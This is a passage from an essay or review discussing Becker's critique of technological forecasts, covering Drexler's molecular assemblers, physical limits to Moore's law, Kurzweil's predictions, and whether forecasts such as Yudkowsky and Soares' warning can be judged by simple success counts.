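Belief alone can't make a forecast come true. Drexler's vision has attracted enthusiasts since 1986, but nobody has built his assembler. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on molecular machines, told Becker that shrinking the parts of a car or a bicycle to molecular scale "just makes no sense", because molecules behave so differently from large objects.

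Even Moore's law is now approaching a physical limit. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, and Becker reports that the smallest experimental transistors measure around 0.3. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and a director of Intel, told him that whether the law still holds depends on which version one means. The number of transistors in a package is still rising exponentially, because manufacturers stack them on top of one another, but the cost of each transistor has gone up in the most recent generations. The cost matters more for Kurzweil's forecasts, which depend on how much computing a dollar buys.

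A forecast can also turn out false because people acted on it. Yudkowsky and Soares published their warning in the hope that governments would prevent what it describes. A simple count of successes and failures is therefore misleading for any prediction that people can act on.

Becker complains that Kurzweil writes about what people "will" do with technology instead of what they could choose to do. The history of chips supports Becker. If a forecast comes true because companies and governments treat it as a target, they can also choose a different target. Vinge argued that competition would leave them no real choice. His claim is about politics, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation is not evidence for or against it.
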